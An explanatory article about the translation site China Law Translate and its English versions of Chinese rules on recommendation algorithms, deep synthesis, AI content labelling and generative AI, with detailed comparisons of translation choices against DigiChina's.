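# China Law Translate: Jeremy Daum's translations of Chinese AI regulation

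## How the site works and the Chinese laws behind the AI rules

China Law Translate (CLT) is a free website that publishes unofficial English translations of Chinese laws, regulations and draft rules, along with commentary on them. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer and senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, founded it in 2013. The site covers Chinese public law broadly, from criminal procedure to the protection of minors. In recent years it has added translations of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. China regulates AI through government agency rules based on three broader laws about networks, data and personal information, and has no single AI statute.

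Daum came to AI regulation from another field. His main research subject is criminal procedure, especially the treatment of juveniles and mentally ill people, and he has litigated civil rights and employment discrimination cases in the United States, according to re:publica's conference biography, *Jeremy Daum*. The Wire China (2025) reported that he lived in China for many years before the pandemic and has since moved back. Its profile lists him as a contributing editor at CLT.

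### Translating one sentence at a time

Daum explained the site's origins in an interview for *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015), published on the blog China Law & Policy, which disclosed its own part in the translation project. The volume of rules on criminal procedure prompted him to start the site. China's revised Criminal Procedure Law had 290 articles, and the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecutor's office and the Ministry of Public Security had each issued rules for applying it, with 548, 708 and 376 articles, making 1,922 articles in all. Foreign lawyers and scholars kept translating the same documents separately and rarely shared the results. Daum wanted a place where they could pool the work without a big commitment and argue about how to translate legal terms that exist only in Chinese. He described his motive as "pure selfishness", since he used the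 translations constantly himself.

The site ran on Transposh, an add-on for the WordPress publishing system. As Transblawg's *Crowdsourced Chinese legal translation* noted when CLT was new, Transposh allows both automatic translation and translation by readers. The software split each Chinese text into units of about one sentence. To contribute, a reader opened the editing mode, clicked on a unit and typed a translation or changed the existing one. Once the reader approved the change, every later visitor saw the new wording. Units that nobody had translated stayed in Chinese, so a law could be only partly in English. The software also recorded every change, so Daum could undo vandalism by rolling the text back.

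Contributors who logged in got credit in the history of each unit, but most seemed to prefer anonymity. Daum offered to credit people who sent in complete translations by name on the page, and to post a PDF of what they had submitted so that nobody would blame them for later edits.

This design made it easy to start translating a law but hard to keep the terms consistent. Legal drafters repeat a term because they mean the same thing each time, but a volunteer translating Article 40 may never have seen how someone else translated the term in Article 3. CLT acknowledged in an early description of itself, which The Living Library reproduced, that some texts were incomplete or "translated less than fluently".

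In 2015 Daum estimated that about 1% of CLT's visitors had ever opened the translation panel, and presumably even fewer translated anything. A small group did the translating, but outsiders can't tell how small because of the anonymous edits. About 20% of the traffic came from people in China, on computers set to Chinese, who were reading Chinese laws in Chinese. Daum's only guess at why was that other Chinese sites split laws over several pages and made them hard to search.

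When the interviewer asked how he guaranteed accuracy, Daum replied, "Oh, hah, I don't." Instead, he let any reader correct a mistake directly or question an odd phrase in the comments. He pointed out that even native speakers disagree about legal terms in their own language. Public correction works well for a page that many bilingual lawyers consult, but less well for an obscure article in a long regulation, where the few people able to spot an error may never open the page.

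In the podcast interview transcribed in The China Project's *How China’s laws and social credit system actually work* (2022), Daum still called the site "Wiki style" and said that anybody who logged on could translate sentence by sentence. He also said he had not appreciated how few people could do the work, because a translator needs to know both Chinese and American law to get the terminology right. Some people joined for a while and moved on, he said, and CLT had not had "a huge number of consistent translators". When Stanford University's DigiChina project drew on a CLT text in 2021, its editors credited China Law Translate "and its editor Jeremy Daum". ChinaFile describes CLT's translations as crowd-sourced, and anyone may contribute, but much of the work probably comes from Daum.

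The site's finances are unclear. Daum told China Law & Policy that translation is expensive, that even paid translations usually need expert review, and that CLT avoided much of this cost through collaboration. He did not say who paid for the hosting or his own hours. He said subscription services' translations were no better in quality than CLT's and that those services concentrated on business law, while CLT emphasised public law.

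It is also unclear whether Daum thinks machine translation has changed the site's purpose. In 2015 he argued that human translators were needed because law is already "a kind of second language", so fluency in Chinese and English is not enough. Since then, it has become possible for anyone to get a rough English version of a Chinese text in seconds. For example, the business news outlet Caixin Global (2025) covered a change to China's Cybersecurity Law in an article with a notice that the English is AI-generated and that the Chinese version prevails. The scarce part of CLT's work is now probably the choice of legal terms, the comparison of drafts and the commentary.

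### Ranks of legal texts and the role of the CAC

Chinese legal texts have a ranking that is easy to miss in English, where "rules", "regulations" and "laws" are often used interchangeably. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes, and then administrative regulations, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issues. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below administrative regulations but still bind companies and individuals. These rules are usually titled "provisions" or "measures". Provinces and cities have their own legislation, and agencies also issue notices and technical standards that carry less formal weight or none.

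Nearly all of China's AI-specific rules are departmental rules, which are issued by agencies. Under the Legislation Law, which ranks the types of legislation, an agency may not add to people's duties or reduce their rights unless a law or a State Council measure gives it a basis, so agencies begin their rules by listing their legal authority. Article 1 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on generative AI, names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a law on scientific and technological progress. An agency can set only modest fines in its own rules and must rely on higher laws for heavier penalties.

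The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the agency responsible for most of the AI rules. It is a state regulator and, under a second name, the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. That office also helps write the laws that the CAC later applies. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a page on a site that tracks the national legislature, lists the office and the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission as principal drafters of the law's 2025 amendment.

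A reader who searches the English text of these laws for "Cyberspace Administration of China" (CAC) may find nothing, because the Chinese drafters used a generic term for the cyberspace authorities, which translators have rendered in different ways. CLT's 2016 version of the Cybersecurity Law has "State network information departments". DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018) has "State cybersecurity and informatization departments". The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has "national cyberspace affairs departments". All three phrases refer to the CAC at the national level, but someone comparing the translations could easily take them for three agencies.

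An agency usually posts a draft of a departmental rule for comment, collects responses from companies and the public, revises the text, often with other ministries, and issues the final version with an effective date. The legislature does not vote on it. The CAC was already working this way when the Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. Clifford Chance's *New PRC Cyber-Security Law comes into Force* (2017) reported that the CAC had issued a series of implementing rules and was asking for comments on others, including rules on sending personal data abroad.

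The Interim Measures took effect only about four months after the draft was published, but amending the Cybersecurity Law took more than three years. According to NPC Observer's chronology, the Party's cyberspace office held a first public consultation in September 2022 and a second in March and April 2025. The Standing Committee then considered the bill in September and October 2025 and passed it on 28 October, and the president signed the order the same day.

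Drafts have no legal force, but they were important to CLT from early on. Daum said in 2015 that drafts of a domestic violence law and a counter-terrorism law were among the site's busiest pages, and that other translators were unlikely to translate such texts. An English draft lets foreign readers respond while the agency is still taking comments. Later, they can compare it with the final version to see what the agency dropped.

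### The three laws that the AI rules cite

The Cybersecurity Law is the oldest of the three. The Standing Committee passed it on 7 November 2016 by 154 votes to none, with one abstention, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. CLT had an English version of the third and final draft online five days before the vote. Practice Source's *China Law Translate Provides Legible English Version Of “Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* preserves a copy.

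The law governs the building, running, maintenance and use of networks in mainland China. Most of its duties fall on "network operators", which include almost any company with an online service. They must protect their systems under a graded security scheme, keep network logs for at least six months and, for services such as instant messaging, refuse users who do not give their real identity. When they find banned information, they must stop its spread, delete it and report it. Banned information includes incitement to subversion, ethnic hatred, and false information that disrupts the economic or social order. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and finance networks, must store personal information and important data in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.

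The Data Security Law, which governs data rather than networks, has a wider reach than that law. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), "data" means "any information record in electronic or other form", and "handling" it runs from collection to disclosure, so a company that gathers text to train an AI model is clearly handling data. The law grades data by its importance and by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. Handlers of "important data" must carry out regular risk assessments, and violations of the stricter system for "core national data" bring fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan. The legislature left much of the law's content to other bodies. Regions and departments draw up their own catalogues of important data, and the CAC, with other departments, writes most of the rules on sending such data abroad. The law also applies to foreign conduct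 that harms China's national security, the public interest or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations.

CLT translated the Data Security Law promptly. The Standing Committee adopted the law on 10 June 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, and it took effect that September. By 29 June, DigiChina had published its own version, which its editor compiled "with frequent reference" to CLT's full text.

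The Personal Information Protection Law, which followed in November 2021, governs how companies and state bodies may collect and use information about identifiable people. Of the three laws, it came closest to regulating AI directly when it was new, because Article 24 covers automated decision-making. Companies that use software to make decisions about people must keep the process transparent and the results fair, and they may not use it to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* lists a CLT translation of the law alongside the legislature's own English text and DigiChina's translation.

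DigiChina's translators published their English version of this law on 20 August 2021, the day it was adopted. According to the revision note in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), two days later they reworded the definition of automated decision-making and changed "retaliatory" to "reciprocal" in another article, which makes that provision sound less hostile to a foreign government. The translators were a team of specialists, so volunteers are not the only ones who make errors of this kind.

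Only the Cybersecurity Law has an article devoted to AI, Article 20, which took effect on 1 January 2026 with the law's first amendments. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some Standing Committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the spread of AI. Under Article 20, in CSET's translation, the state supports basic AI research and the development of key technologies such as algorithms, advances infrastructure such as training data and computing power, "improves AI ethical norms" and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. The summary in the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) covers the support for research and infrastructure but omits the ethics and risk clauses, which makes the article look like industrial policy alone. A second paragraph of the article, on using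 AI to improve cybersecurity, expands a sentence about "new network technologies" that was already in the 2016 law.

In late November 2025, NPC Observer listed the full amended text only in Chinese, and CSET's English translation is dated April 2026. The translation merges the amendments into the 2016 law, and at least one cross-reference seems to be wrong. Article 36 refers operators of critical infrastructure to Article 21 for their basic security duties, but under the new numbering those duties are in Article 23, and Article 21 is about publicity and education.

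The amendments that affect companies most directly raise fines. For operators of critical infrastructure that neglect their security duties, the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) where the consequences are especially grave. For other network operators, including companies that offer AI services online, it rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan where the consequences are grave, as in a large data leak. Article 20 itself imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties. Caixin Global interpreted the amendment as part of a shift from a single, comprehensive AI law, which had stalled, towards a more flexible framework. AI companies' obligations in China therefore still depend mostly on departmental rules.

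## Translating the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and content labels

China Law Translate has published English versions of three sets of departmental rules on algorithms and AI-made media. The algorithm rules took effect in 2022. The deep synthesis rules followed in 2023 and use the same filing system. The labelling measures of 2025 specify how companies must make the labels that the deep synthesis rules already required.

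### The algorithm rules

The CAC issued the algorithm rules on 31 December 2021 with the ministries for industry and public security and the national market regulator. It posted the text on 4 January 2022, and the rules took effect on 1 March. The copy of CLT's English version on *Algorithm Recommendation Provisions*, a page of the online AI reference Longterm Wiki, is also dated 4 January. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) appeared on 10 January.

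DigiChina had already translated the draft, so its editor Graham Webster could list the changes. The agencies had dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". They had added protections for older users and bans on algorithmic fake news and on using algorithms for unfair competition. Webster thanked Daum for pointing out that the fake news ban resembled a 2019 rule on online audio and video.

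The rules apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to decide what information people receive. Much of the text concerns political control. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" (Article 6) and display content that fits them on front pages and in lists of trending searches (Article 11). They may not distribute news from outlets the state has not approved (Article 13).

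Foreign coverage has paid more attention to the user's right to turn off recommendations. Under Article 17, a provider must either let users choose results that do not target their personal characteristics or give them a convenient way to turn recommendations off. A company can therefore comply by offering a feed that an algorithm still ranks, but without personal profiling. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), a law article on search engines and copyright, notes that a general algorithm still operates after a user opts out of the personalised one. Users may also delete the tags that describe their interests, and a provider must give them an explanation if its algorithm has a major influence on their rights.

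Companies acted on Article 17 quickly. By mid-March 2022, Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok), Baidu, Taobao and WeChat all let users turn off recommendation algorithms, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* (2022), a Chinese commentary that the Washington think tank CSIS published in Chinese and English, presented this option as a world first and contrasted it with the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which had then passed only a parliamentary committee. But the European text it quoted barred targeted advertising without a user's explicit permission, while Article 17 leaves personalisation on until the user objects.

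Two articles protect people's money and working conditions. Article 21 bars sellers from using a consumer's habits or preferences to set unreasonably different prices or terms. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work to people, such as food delivery apps, to protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders, calculate pay and set working hours. Neither article has a numerical limit or a fine of its own. Under Article 31, officials can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) for breaking some other rules, such as the one on the off switch, and refusing to correct the problem. For price discrimination and the treatment of workers, Article 32 refers officials to other laws and rules, so the protection depends on consumer and labour law.

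Algorithm filing, under Article 24, applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly those through which people can sway or organise a large public. Within 10 working days of launching, a provider submits:

- its name, the form of the service and its field of application
- the type of algorithm
- a self-assessment report
- the information it intends to make public

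If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office issues a filing number within 30 working days. The provider displays the number on its website or app. It must report changes within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. Completeness is the only test in Article 25, so the number alone does not show that officials examined the algorithm and found it safe.

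*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of China and the UK, found that companies submit extensive technical data to China's register, but the public sees only a summary with the algorithm's category, the company, the product, the purpose and the filing number. The paper also casts doubt on whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

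### CLT and DigiChina side by side

Article 3 covers which officials supervise a company, and its second paragraph is about local government. In CLT's translation, part of the work goes to "relevant local departments such as for telecommunications, public security, and market regulation". In DigiChina's, it goes to "The State Council telecommunications, public security, market regulation and other such relevant departments", which are central bodies. The Chinese text, which DigiChina prints below its translation, has 地方 ("local"), so CLT is right. A company relying on DigiChina's version would expect supervision from central departments, when it could come from a city's police or market regulator. DigiChina's translator probably carried the phrase over from the previous paragraph, which does concern central departments.

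In Article 2, which lists the types of algorithm that the rules cover, DigiChina's version is better.

| Chinese | CLT | DigiChina | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 生成合成 | generation and synthesis | generative or synthetic | making text, images or sound |
| 个性化推送 | individualized pushing | personalized recommendation | a feed chosen for one user |
| 排序精选 | sequence refinement | ranking and selection | trending lists and featured items |
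| 检索过滤 | search filtering | search filter | search results |
| 调度决策 | schedule decision-making | dispatching and decision-making | assigning deliveries or rides |

An English reader can learn very little from the phrase "sequence refinement." The Chinese combines the ordinary word for ranking with the word apps use for featured picks. "Schedule decision-making" might make readers think of a calendar, while "dispatching" would make them think of the delivery platforms in Article 20.

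*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* has wording close to CLT's, though it cites a different legal database. Its paraphrase, that the algorithms "generate and synthesize individualized pushing of content", merges the first two types on the list. This hides the separate listing of generation in the Chinese text, which brought algorithms that create content under these rules in March 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

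DigiChina made another mistake in Article 12, where its translation encourages providers to use "content de-weighting". The Chinese term, 去重, means removing duplicates. The character 重 can mean "repeat" or "weight", depending on its pronunciation, and the translator seems to have chosen the wrong meaning. English readers could therefore think the agencies want platforms to push some content down the rankings, when the agencies are encouraging them to stop showing people the same thing repeatedly.

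Translated titles can also mislead readers about a text's legal rank. CLT and DigiChina both call the text "provisions", which suits a departmental rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), an English version of the agency's web page, uses "regulations", a word that usually refers to higher-ranking State Council texts. This version looks like machine translation, because it calls the agency the "State Internet Information Office" at the top and the "Cyberspace Administration of China" a few lines later, although the Chinese name is the same in both places.

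Readers can move between CLT's and DigiChina's vocabularies without noticing. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, uses CLT's translations of the deep synthesis rules and the labelling measures, but its version of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* has DigiChina's wording.

### Deep synthesis

The CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. CLT's full translation is in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

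CLT's "deep synthesis" is a literal translation of 深度合成. Chinese has a separate word for deepfake, 深度伪造 ("deep forgery"), but the drafters chose the neutral term. Translating it as "deepfake" would be wrong because the definition in Article 23 includes question-and-answer dialogue, music generation, image restoration and 3D reconstruction as well as face swapping and voice imitation, and many of these uses deceive nobody. The definition is also wide enough to include chatbots, so companies offering them had duties under these rules before the Interim Measures on generative AI existed.

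The rules divide responsibility among the company that offers a service, its "technical supporters" and the users who make or share content. A technical supporter might be a firm that supplies a face-swapping model to someone else's app. The service provider has the most duties. It must verify users' real identities before letting them publish (Article 9), review their inputs and the results (Article 10), and act to dispel rumours when someone uses the service to spread false information (Article 11). Providers and technical supporters must both manage training data securely. They must also arrange security assessments for tools that generate or edit faces or voices, or that produce other content that might involve national security or the country's image (Article 15).

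Article 14 requires providers and technical supporters to prompt users who edit a person's face or voice to notify that person and get their "independent consent". The provider does not have to obtain the consent itself, so it could show the prompt without knowing whether the person agreed. CLT's "independent" is slightly inaccurate. The Chinese term, 单独同意, comes from the Personal Information Protection Law and means separate consent, given for this specific use and not as part of a general agreement. An English reader could take "independent" to mean only that nobody pressured the person.

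The rules set out two kinds of label. Under Article 16, providers must add a technical mark that does not interfere with use of the content, and keep logs. Under Article 17, they must add a conspicuous label where the content might confuse or mislead the public, for services such as those that generate text imitating a human writer, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. Providers of other deep synthesis services need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone from using technical means to remove, alter or hide either kind of label.

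Article 19 extends algorithm filing to deep synthesis providers that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to technical supporters. The Chinese text expressly requires providers to file under the algorithm rules. That reference is missing from AGORA's copy of CLT's translation, so its readers learn that companies must file but not under which procedure. CLT's translation of the definition of deep synthesis obscures another link between the two rules. It uses "generative sequencing algorithms" for 生成合成类算法, the first type of algorithm in Article 2 of the algorithm rules, where CLT had translated the same words as "generation and synthesis". This is the consistency problem that came with translating sentence by sentence, here across two documents.

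### Visible and hidden labels

China issued the labelling measures on 7 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. According to CLT's translation, which AGORA reproduces in *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), they apply to online services that already fall under earlier rules: the algorithm rules, the deep synthesis rules or the Interim Measures.

Article 3 distinguishes explicit labels, which users can clearly see or hear, from implicit labels, which companies place in a file's data, where users do not easily notice them. Article 4 requires explicit labels on content that already needed a conspicuous label under the deep synthesis rules. An image needs a visible notice in a suitable place. A video needs one on its opening screen or around the player, and an audio clip needs a spoken notice, a distinctive sound or a notice in the interface. If users can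 download or copy the content, the file must keep its explicit label.

The implicit label goes into the metadata, the descriptive information in a file's header. Under Article 5, it must include the content's attributes, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. A screenshot of a labelled picture normally lacks the original's metadata, whereas a watermark can be part of the image or sound itself.

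Platforms where people share content have to check for labels under Article 6, and what they tell viewers depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata has an implicit label, the platform must state that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no implicit label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must warn that it might be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI generation, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

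In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, which could help officials trace how the content spread. Users must also declare AI-generated content when they post it (Article 10).

Under a large exception in Article 9, a provider may supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for it and the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Someone making an advertisement can therefore get an image without an explicit label, but so can someone who ignores the agreement and intends to deceive people. The provider must still add an implicit label, so a platform may be able to identify the image as AI-generated if the metadata survives.

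The measures leave much of the detail to a national standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the standard sets out the specifications and operating procedures for labels. It is mandatory, unlike many Chinese technical standards, and Article 11 of the measures requires providers to comply with mandatory standards. An engineer who has to build the labels therefore needs more than an English translation of the measures.

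### "Labeling" or "identifying"

Some English versions of the 2025 title refer to "identifying" AI-generated content where CLT has "labeling". The Chinese word, 标识 (*biaoshi*), means to mark something, or the mark itself. It is also part of the computing term for "identifier", which may explain the confusion. Most of the measures require the company that generates an image to mark it. "Identifying" makes it sound as if the company's main duty were to run software that recognises AI images, which is technically much harder. Only platforms have to look for traces of AI in other people's content, and only when both the metadata and the user's declaration are missing.

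Article 9 of the algorithm rules is a good check because it uses both words. Providers must keep a database to identify (识别, *shibie*) illegal and harmful information. They must also put a conspicuous mark (标识) on unmarked synthetic content before it can circulate further. DigiChina distinguishes the two words but omits "conspicuous", which appears twice in the Chinese sentence on marking, so its translation seems to allow a mark that nobody would notice.

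CLT chose the right word for 标识 in the title of the labelling measures but has not always used it. Article 16 of its deep synthesis translation requires providers to attach "symbols", although the Chinese term is the same. Article 5 of the labelling measures refers to Article 16 for implicit labels, so a reader who looks it up finds a different term for the same thing. CLT also writes "security assessments" in the deep synthesis rules and "safety assessments" in the labelling measures. The Chinese word 安全 covers both meanings, but translating it in two ways could lead a company to mistake one procedure for two.

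### Human-like AI companions

CLT has also translated the draft and final versions of China's 2026 measures on AI services that imitate a human personality. Five agencies, including the CAC, issued the final text on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*), and it took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, according to the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers may not induce emotional dependence or offer minors virtual partners or relatives (*When AI Companions Disappear*, 2026). Several large providers restricted or retired user-created characters before the measures took effect, while other companion services adjusted and carried on, but the study does not treat this as proof that the measures caused any particular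 closure. Under the penalties, which *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes in CLT's translation, officials can order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious, and can fine it up to 200,000 yuan where there is harm to someone's life or health.

English readers may have trouble finding these measures by name because CLT calls the services "human-like", DLA Piper calls them "humanised", and *When AI Companions Disappear* calls them "anthropomorphic". CLT's "security" may also mislead. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers "major security threats" in its service to respond, for instance by limiting functions or shutting the service down. The Chinese word for security also means safety, so the duty could cover a chatbot that endangers its own users, though an English reader will probably think of hackers.

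## The generative AI rules from draft to final, and scholars' drafts of an AI law

China's rules on generative AI changed considerably between the draft of April 2023 and the final version three months later. CLT published translations of both. The CAC released the draft on 11 April, and CLT's English version was online by 14 April, when Irene Zhang (2023) quoted it in *China's New AI Regulations*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) made a second translation for DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and DigiChina's editor consulted CLT's version.

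The CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures, on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. CLT's translation is dated 13 July. According to the cached copy in Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures*, CLT's page opens with links to a chart comparing the draft with the final rules and to a note on the key changes. The chart is useful because the agencies renumbered many articles. For example, the duty to label generated images moved from Article 16 to Article 12.

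### What changed between April and July 2023

The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft with CLT's translation of the final text, which is available in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
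| Output | Must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such requirement |
| Banned output | Filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining (Art. 15) | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to officials, with no retraining deadline (Art. 14) |
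| Security assessment | All services, before public launch (Art. 6) | Only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Profiling from users' input | Banned (Art. 11) | No specific ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users (Art. 10) | Protect minors (Art. 10) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws have no penalty (Art. 20) | No separate fine (Art. 21) |

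The scope also changed, though perhaps by less than English readers would think. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as services to the public. Under that wording, a university laboratory would have to comply even if nobody outside it could use its model. The final Article 2 expressly excludes companies, research institutions and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

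However, the Chinese draft, which DigiChina prints below its translation, puts development, use and public service into a single condition, so it seems to cover only those who develop or use these products to serve the public. Luo, Dan and colleagues (2023), writing for the law firm Covington, read it that way in April, describing the regulated services as those "provided to the public in mainland China". The agencies may therefore have been clarifying the scope more than narrowing it.

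In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a comparison of the draft and final texts for the Future of Privacy Forum, Sun and Zeng asked whether the draft covered a service licensed to one Chinese company for its own staff. They consider the exclusion in the final text only a partial answer, although an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account supported internal use. Under Article 22, companies that offer generative AI through a programming interface also count as providers.

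The draft already covered services to the public in China and set no condition on where the provider was based, although Sun and Zeng describe the final Article 2 as newly reaching foreign providers. Article 20 is new. It lets the CAC ask other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice probably means blocking them. Sun and Zeng link the change to Chinese users who got around foreign companies' restrictions, for example by buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao.

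The new wording on training data matters most to developers. A company that scrapes billions of web pages cannot guarantee that they are all true, but it can filter out poor sources and check samples. Sun and Zeng call the change a move from a duty about results to a duty about conduct. The Library of Congress reported that the agencies had also removed the wording that made providers responsible for the legality of their data sources. That report could mislead a developer, because the final Article 7 still requires "data and foundational models that have lawful sources". Article 4 also still includes "fake and harmful information" in its list of banned content, so false output did not become acceptable.

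The draft required real-name checks, but the final Interim Measures do not. Longterm Wiki's summary of the final text mistakenly lists real-name verification among users' duties. The deletion does not guarantee anonymity, because the identity checks in the deep synthesis rules still apply to chatbots.

Removing the three-month deadline was only partly a concession to companies. Irene Zhang had read the three months as a grace period that might save officials from shutting down too many AI products. The final rules drop that period and require providers to report illegal content to the authorities. Providers are still expected to correct the model, for instance by retraining it, but can take longer than three months if officials accept the delay.

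The final rules dropped the draft's fine, but a chatbot company that mishandles personal data can still be fined. Article 21 first refers officials to higher laws, several of which allow much heavier fines than the draft did. If those laws set no penalty, officials can only issue warnings, public criticism and correction orders or, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The draft already expressed state support for innovation in algorithms and frameworks, but the final text goes much further. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and promises "tolerant and cautious" management, CLT's translation of a stock phrase in Chinese policy on new industries. Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, shared computing resources and public platforms for training data. These articles give companies no right to demand data or computing power, but they suggest how officials should use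 their discretion when applying the rest of the rules.

Sun and Zeng think comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry, influenced the revisions. They infer this from public statements and the timing, and the CAC may have had other reasons. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, also from Covington, notes that several final provisions remain vague, "potentially by design".

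### "[mainland]" and a lost word

CLT writes "the [mainland] PRC" in Articles 2 and 20. The Chinese term, 境内, means only "within the territory", and the square brackets mark "mainland" as the translator's addition. DigiChina added the same word to its translation of the draft. Without "mainland", an English reader might think a chatbot offered only in Hong Kong had to follow the Interim Measures. Hong Kong is part of the People's Republic but has its own legal system, and mainland departmental rules do not normally apply there.

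The insertion explains the legal effect of the Chinese term as well as its literal meaning. It matters in Article 20, where a Hong Kong company serving users in Shanghai counts as a provider from outside the mainland. But in the last paragraph of Article 2, CLT puts "(mainland)" in round brackets, which it also uses for the agencies' own asides, so a reader can't tell that the word is an addition.

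Article 19 has a less helpful change. In CLT's version, inspectors can ask providers to explain the "sources, models, types" of their training data. Sun and Zeng have "source, scale and types", which makes more sense. The translator probably confused 规模 (scale) with 模型 (model), which share a character. CLT's April translation of the draft, as Irene Zhang quoted it, correctly listed "sources, scale, types, and quality". Someone using only CLT's final translation would not know that officials can ask how much data a company used.

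Sun and Zeng also interpret Article 19 as requiring providers to hand over their training data and algorithms. CLT's less definite wording requires providers to explain them and give "necessary technical, data, and other supports", which might or might not include a full copy of the data.

### Daum and Schaefer on the draft

Daum discussed the draft on the Sinica Podcast with Kendra Schaefer, a technology specialist at the consultancy Trivium. The China Project published the transcript as *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. The March 2023 date in its web address must be wrong, because the draft did not exist then. They must have recorded the episode in the last days of April, because the host, Kaiser Kuo, said the CAC had published the draft "earlier this month" and paid tribute to the singer Harry Belafonte, who died on 25 April.

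Daum saw the draft as a continuation of China's existing approach to regulation. He recalled Bill Clinton's remark that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall, and said China keeps trying to do it as the internet changes. Livestreaming, comment sections, recommendation algorithms and then generative AI each got their own rules, but the government's concerns stayed much the same: social instability, misinformation and, more recently, personal data. He saw little difference between the definitions of generative AI and deep synthesis, and was surprised that new rules had come so soon after the deep synthesis rules took effect.

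He called the draft "a band aid" and thought foreign governments and media too often gave such rules the same weight as China's long-term plans, such as those for data markets. He also objected to treating the draft as censorship alone. His overview divided it into content controls, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation and data protection. He said China's censorship was unusually broad, but other countries were dealing with the other problems too.

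Both speakers thought the draft's training data requirements were unworkable. Schaefer said a company could not train a model on the whole internet if it had to guarantee that the data was accurate and objective. Daum gave the example of a file of a famous unicorn picture, which may be an accurate copy of the artwork even though unicorns do not exist. He considered the copyright clause circular, because it banned data that infringed copyright without settling whether training on a copyrighted work is an infringement. The final Article 7 prohibits providers from infringing intellectual property rights but does not settle that question either.

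They disagreed about what would happen next. Schaefer expected companies, at least at first, to build AI for narrow business purposes. A carmaker, for instance, could train a system on its own customer data and show regulators exactly what it did. Daum, playing "devil's advocate", expected AI-generated content to keep spreading across Chinese social media because people wanted it and foreign tools would be hard to keep out. He also argued that officials enforce speech rules mainly when content causes a disturbance, though he accepted that the threat of enforcement discourages harmless speech as well.

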